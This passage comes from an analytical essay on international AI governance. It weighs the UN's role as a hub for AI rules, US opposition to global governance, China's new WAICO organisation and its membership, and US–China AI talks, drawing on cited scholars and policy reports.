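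Voluntary texts can still matter if others use them. Jiang and Jiang collect examples for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Tanzania used it to shape a national strategy, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations listed it as a source for its own guide, and Colombia's Constitutional Court cited it in a ruling on judges' use of generative AI. These are good examples of the UN text serving as a hub, since a national court or a regional body took the binding step. But they come from countries that don't build frontier models, so they offer little evidence about whether UN texts could influence the countries that do.

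### Can the UN do the job?

Critics doubt that one organisation could cover such a varied technology. A chatbot, a driverless car and an autonomous weapon need different rules, written by different people. Tang adds that AI has no clear "governance anchor point". Governments can observe trade or climate change through physical things, whereas algorithms, data and models move freely online. According to Jiang and Jiang, scholars at Brookings would prefer several institutions to share the work, with the UN focusing on what it already does well, such as capacity-building.

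One objection is that the UN is itself many organisations. The International Telecommunication Union sets standards for automated driving, the World Health Organization has guidance on AI in health, and UNICEF has guidance on AI and children. A UN survey published in July 2025 listed 729 AI projects across 53 UN entities, and the number of projects had grown by 79% in a year.

Jiang and Jiang acknowledge that this variety causes problems. No single department coordinates the work, responsibilities overlap, and they fear that parts of the UN will end up competing with one another. They mention a new UN office for digital technologies but don't think it has solved the problem, so the UN itself has a smaller version of the fragmentation that Xue wants it to fix.

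A more familiar complaint is that the UN is slow. UN talks on autonomous weapons lasted 13 years before governments agreed, in November 2026, to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. Consensus also makes texts shallower. Jiang and Jiang accept that reaching it means avoiding sensitive subjects, and they worry that a minimal agreement on civilian AI could hold back a deeper one.

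Defenders can point out that the General Assembly doesn't need consensus. The vote on the panel showed that a majority can go ahead over American objections. But this is easy only when the majority is appointing experts or passing a recommendation. It cannot make the losing side obey a rule on frontier models.

A better defence is that a hub doesn't have to be fast. If the OECD, national safety institutes and individual governments can act first, the UN can compare and connect their work afterwards. A sole rule-maker this slow would fail, because its rules would always be written for older models. Slowness is tolerable in the arrangement that Zeng and Xue describe, though a slow hub wouldn't help much in an emergency.

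Companies are harder to deal with because the UN has no direct authority over the firms that build frontier models, as the Chinese scholars acknowledge. Tang says that companies control the foundation models and huge amounts of user data, and Song says that companies have doubts about a government-led system and resist it.

Some companies do take part. Microsoft and Meta joined the discussion when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, and eight organisations, including Microsoft, Lenovo and LG AI Research, promised UNESCO in February 2024 that they would apply its recommendation. Jiang and Jiang count such promises as support for the main channel. The promises are weak evidence of support, because a company can improve its reputation and win customers by making them without giving up much. CSIS makes a similar point about the Dialogue.

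The stronger reply is that international law normally applies to companies through governments. If the governments that host the main developers agreed on a rule at the UN, they could enforce it, much as the US government enforced its export order against Anthropic. The UN therefore lacks power over companies mostly because a few states, above all the United States and China, have not agreed on rules.

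At the Security Council on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS found that the United States was the only country to push back. The United States also stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day.

If Kratsios is taken literally, he was rejecting a sole rule-maker, which neither the Chinese scholars nor Guterres proposes. Guterres said the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD and the G7. But a clearer definition of "main channel" probably wouldn't persuade Washington. CSIS reads Kratsios's speech as sceptical even of voluntary agreements. In its AI plan, the administration complains that international efforts favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing Chinese influence. It wants instead to make American technology and standards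 the global norm by exporting them. Kratsios also called the focus on existential risk an "ideological fixation", so he sees less need for global rules.

American policy could change again. The United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution only 18 months before that speech, and the UN can keep a forum open until a later president wants to use it. But CSIS judges that the American refusal "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", and Jiang and Jiang concede that the UN needs its richest and most technologically advanced members to cooperate. They still think the UN is irreplaceable for building minimal consensus, keeping different mechanisms coherent and making sure developing countries take part. The UN can do all of this without the United States, but it falls well short of governing frontier AI.

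Washington is willing to discuss AI in some settings, and has agreed to hold a dialogue with Beijing. Xue's version of the main channel allows for this, since he wants China to join bilateral talks too. But it means that the two countries whose competition he blames for the fragmentation will be discussing AI outside the UN.

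## Whether China's conduct fits the argument

Hypocrisy or self-interest on China's part would not refute its argument, because the G7 would have no standing to write rules for Kenya even if China regularly broke its own principles. But governments deciding whether to make rules at the UN also need to know whether China would accept a rule it disliked, and its conduct is better evidence of that than its speeches.

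Two of China's recent moves seem to conflict with the argument. In May 2026 it agreed to discuss AI with the United States alone, and in July it founded an AI organisation outside the UN.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. It said it wanted to practise multilateralism and answer the Global South's call to close the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement. Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and a 38th had joined by mid-August.

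The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the first 37 by region:

| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Africa | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | 1 | 3 |
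| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The 37 countries include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa as well as Russia, Iran and Belarus. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and India is not among them.

WAICO has hardly begun work. Its founding agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first to ratify and was still helping to set up the organisation, according to Xinhua. For now, judgements about WAICO rest on its founding text and its sponsors' promises.

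Under that text, WAICO is an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese news outlet Caixin, places it "outside the United Nations system". António Guterres attended the signing, which suggests he doesn't see WAICO as a threat, but his presence gives it no UN status. According to UN News' *Guterres*, he told the Shanghai conference the next day that AI should not be left to "a handful of countries or companies" and that all states should take part in governing it. Chinese officials would agree with both statements, although most nations have no seat in WAICO.

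### Is WAICO a small circle?

Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no conditions. But Magliveras notes that the Council, its decision-making body, must approve each applicant. Strictly speaking, this makes WAICO a club, since its members choose who may join. The UN also votes on new members, though, so the rule matters less than how WAICO's members use it.

The Russian analyst Sytnik (2026) explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that each member has one vote in the Council. The Council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 voted, 13 could keep an applicant out, but China could not do it alone. An application from Japan or the United States would be the real test of how open membership is, but neither looks likely to apply. A rule that admits any "state" also does not help Taiwan, the main maker of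 AI chips, because China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan has no seat at the UN either.

Countries outside WAICO don't lose much so far. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years to developing countries, not specifically to WAICO's members, and anyone can download the many Chinese models that developers publish openly. But countries that stay out will miss a platform for matching members that need AI with members that supply it. They will also have no vote when members "align and coordinate" their rules and technical standards, which is one of WAICO's listed functions. If Chinese firms build products to those standards, customers outside WAICO will get standards they did not help write. The American-launched network of AI safety institutes creates the same problem for countries outside it.

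Members do not have to choose a side either. Kenya was a founding member of that network and also signed up to WAICO, while Brazil and Senegal belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. The pressure to choose comes from Washington, which in August was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

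On present evidence, WAICO is much more open than Pax Silica, but this could change. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open models. If China did this and exempted WAICO's members, it would have its own version of the "trusted partners" scheme that the G7 discussed in June.

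### Does WAICO undercut the UN?

WAICO could be open to everyone and still weaken the UN's claim to be the main channel. In a People's Daily interview at the end of July, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue Lan called the idea that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas "a complete misconception". He said the UN has legitimacy and the power to bring countries together, but many issues still "need to be translated into concrete action". In his view, WAICO would complement the UN by taking that action.

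Xue's answer is consistent with his view of the UN as a hub, and Zeng Yi had expected new groups to appear around such a hub. But the UN is also doing practical work itself. Guterres said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, and that he would soon make recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Capacity-building is also WAICO's main task. Xue has complained all year that too many bodies overlap, and China has now added another. He could reply that a new body was the only way to get things done quickly, but the G7's defenders make the same argument.

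Magliveras thinks WAICO could go further and produce binding principles that UN negotiators would find hard to ignore. He describes the UN as "in tatters" and expects newcomers to usurp its role. Binding principles would require agreement among dozens of governments as different as Brazil and Belarus, and nothing so far suggests that they plan to adopt any.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, makes a more modest prediction in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). She suggests that WAICO may give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". Its 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. If they voted together, they would be acting as a caucus inside the UN, much as the European Union's members do, and China would have more reason to keep decisions there.

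### Talks with the United States

Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. The two governments had met once before on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, described the new dialogue in the DigiChina forum as "still taking shape". Pekingnology later cited reports that the first talks would be in mid-September. In October Wang Yi said that the two countries should discuss rules for the whole world.

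Researchers at Fu Ying's centre and other Chinese universities had prepared a defence of such talks. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays dated June, Sun Chenghao denies that cooperation would create "any form of a 'G2' model". He says the two countries have special responsibilities because of their technology, industry and influence, and that no global framework can work without both of them. Fu makes a similar point about the responsibility of major powers. People also use this argument from capability to defend clubs.

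Whether the talks are compatible with equal participation depends on their subject. In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a hotline for incidents involving military AI. The two sides would use it to exchange a few facts quickly, such as which sector an incident has affected, whether the signals might be fake, and what they have done to contain it. Such a hotline binds only the two countries that set it up, and everyone else benefits if it prevents a war, so a country left out of it, such as Kenya, has no grievance.

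Rules for other countries are harder to defend. Sun wants China and the United States to promote ways of grading AI risks that are "acceptable to a broader range of countries". He also suggests that they first persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the pledge on nuclear weapons, and then take it to the UN. That order makes sense for a promise about nuclear weapons, which few states have. If Beijing and Washington followed it for civilian AI, the General Assembly would receive a text that two governments had already settled. Chinese officials object when the G7 does something similar. The two governments could avoid the contradiction by letting other states amend the text.

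China's record on military AI is mixed as well. It joined a call to action at a summit in The Hague in 2023, but did not endorse the more detailed blueprint from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. Neither summit was a UN event, so China's preference for the UN could explain why it held back in Seoul but not why it signed in The Hague.

Qi describes China's approach to military AI as more regulatory than the American one, but his examples don't really support this. The Chinese ones are diplomatic papers that call on all countries to be prudent, whereas the main American one is a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them. China argues for UN rules on military AI, but the UN's scientific panel, its Global Dialogue and WAICO all exclude the subject.

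### What China stands to gain

China would benefit most if other governments came to see American chip controls as illegitimate. Its diplomats hardly hide this interest, since they raise the controls in the same speeches as the rights of poor countries.

China also wants customers. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, calls WAICO a "deliberate counterweight" to Western-led bodies and a way of moving developing countries onto China's AI "stack", meaning its models and the technology that supports them. She thinks the popularity of open Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make the world dependent on them. Xue said in his July interview that "the benefits flow both ways": Chinese companies could help to deploy AI and build infrastructure in developing countries, and new uses invented there could improve AI in China.

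The profits may disappoint because, as Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection, nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can run. Openness also limits dependence, since a ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it even if Beijing objects, whereas users of Anthropic's most capable models lost access overnight in June. The worry about dependence is stronger for data centres and maintenance contracts, because a country can't download and keep its own copy of them.

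### Sovereignty and censorship

Critics also say that China's language about sovereignty protects its censorship and surveillance from outside standards. A Chinese position paper on cyber governance, released a week after the WAICO signing and quoted by Stanciuc, asks countries to "respect each other's digital sovereignty" and asserts their right to choose their own path of technological development. The 2023 Initiative similarly asks for respect for national differences in policy.

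Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that in practice such language means deferring to state control of information. He adds that China is selective even within the UN system, preferring government-run processes to those, like the Internet Governance Forum, that give companies and civil groups a larger role.

China's stated reason is that sovereignty protects weaker countries. The Initiative opposes using an advantage in AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's affairs, and a small state might well want that protection from both American and Chinese companies. But the same clause would support both a government that orders a foreign supplier to keep hospital records in the country and one that orders the supplier to help identify protesters. Chinese officials could distinguish the two cases by accepting that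 human rights limit what a government may demand. The UN Charter gives them a basis for this, because its purposes include promoting respect for human rights, and WAICO has promised to follow those purposes.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Lodz in Poland, found that China's UN speeches on AI leave out domestic surveillance. Few governments volunteer such information about themselves, so the omission is not strong evidence of a plan to protect that surveillance. But it does mean that China has not explained at the UN the limits of its idea of sovereignty.

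### The message and its reception

The study covers 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used text-analysis software to label passages by theme, including development, governance, security and AI. Development accounted for 32.8% of the labelled passages and governance for 7.7%.

These figures cover speeches on every subject, from peacekeeping to climate, and only 3.8% of the labelled passages were about AI. AI appeared in the same passage as another theme 412 times. Development accounted for 40% of these overlaps and governance for 29.4%, so governance is much more prominent when Chinese diplomats discuss AI. Criticism of the West accounted for only seven. The complaint about small circles is therefore a small part of what China tells the UN about AI, even though it attracts much of the attention abroad.

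The count is weak evidence of motive, because a diplomat who wants to help poor countries and one who wants to sell them data centres would both talk about development. The study also doesn't compare China's speeches with other countries', so it can't show whether China's emphasis is unusual.

Many developing countries like the offer. Ethiopia's technology ministry said joining WAICO reflected its "growing commitment" to AI and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Xue's interviewer recalled that an Ethiopian representative in Shanghai liked Chinese AI for a more practical reason, its support for Amharic. In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, the Pakistani columnist Hasan Muhammad (2026) welcomed a more representative era, though he was writing for a Chinese state outlet.

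Others are more guarded. The Indian think tank CLAWS (2026) notes that WAICO offers training and access without any test of a country's values, but thinks China is seeking a first-mover advantage and leadership of AI governance. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

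Schaefer said in July that she would wait for a broader range of countries to sign before believing that WAICO was gaining traction. The eight that joined at the end of that month included Vietnam and Georgia, but also Iran and Sudan, and only 13 of Africa's 54 states were among the first 37 members. Far more countries had sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity-building, but sponsorship required nothing more of them, whereas WAICO's members will have to pay annual contributions and may have to justify their membership to Washington.
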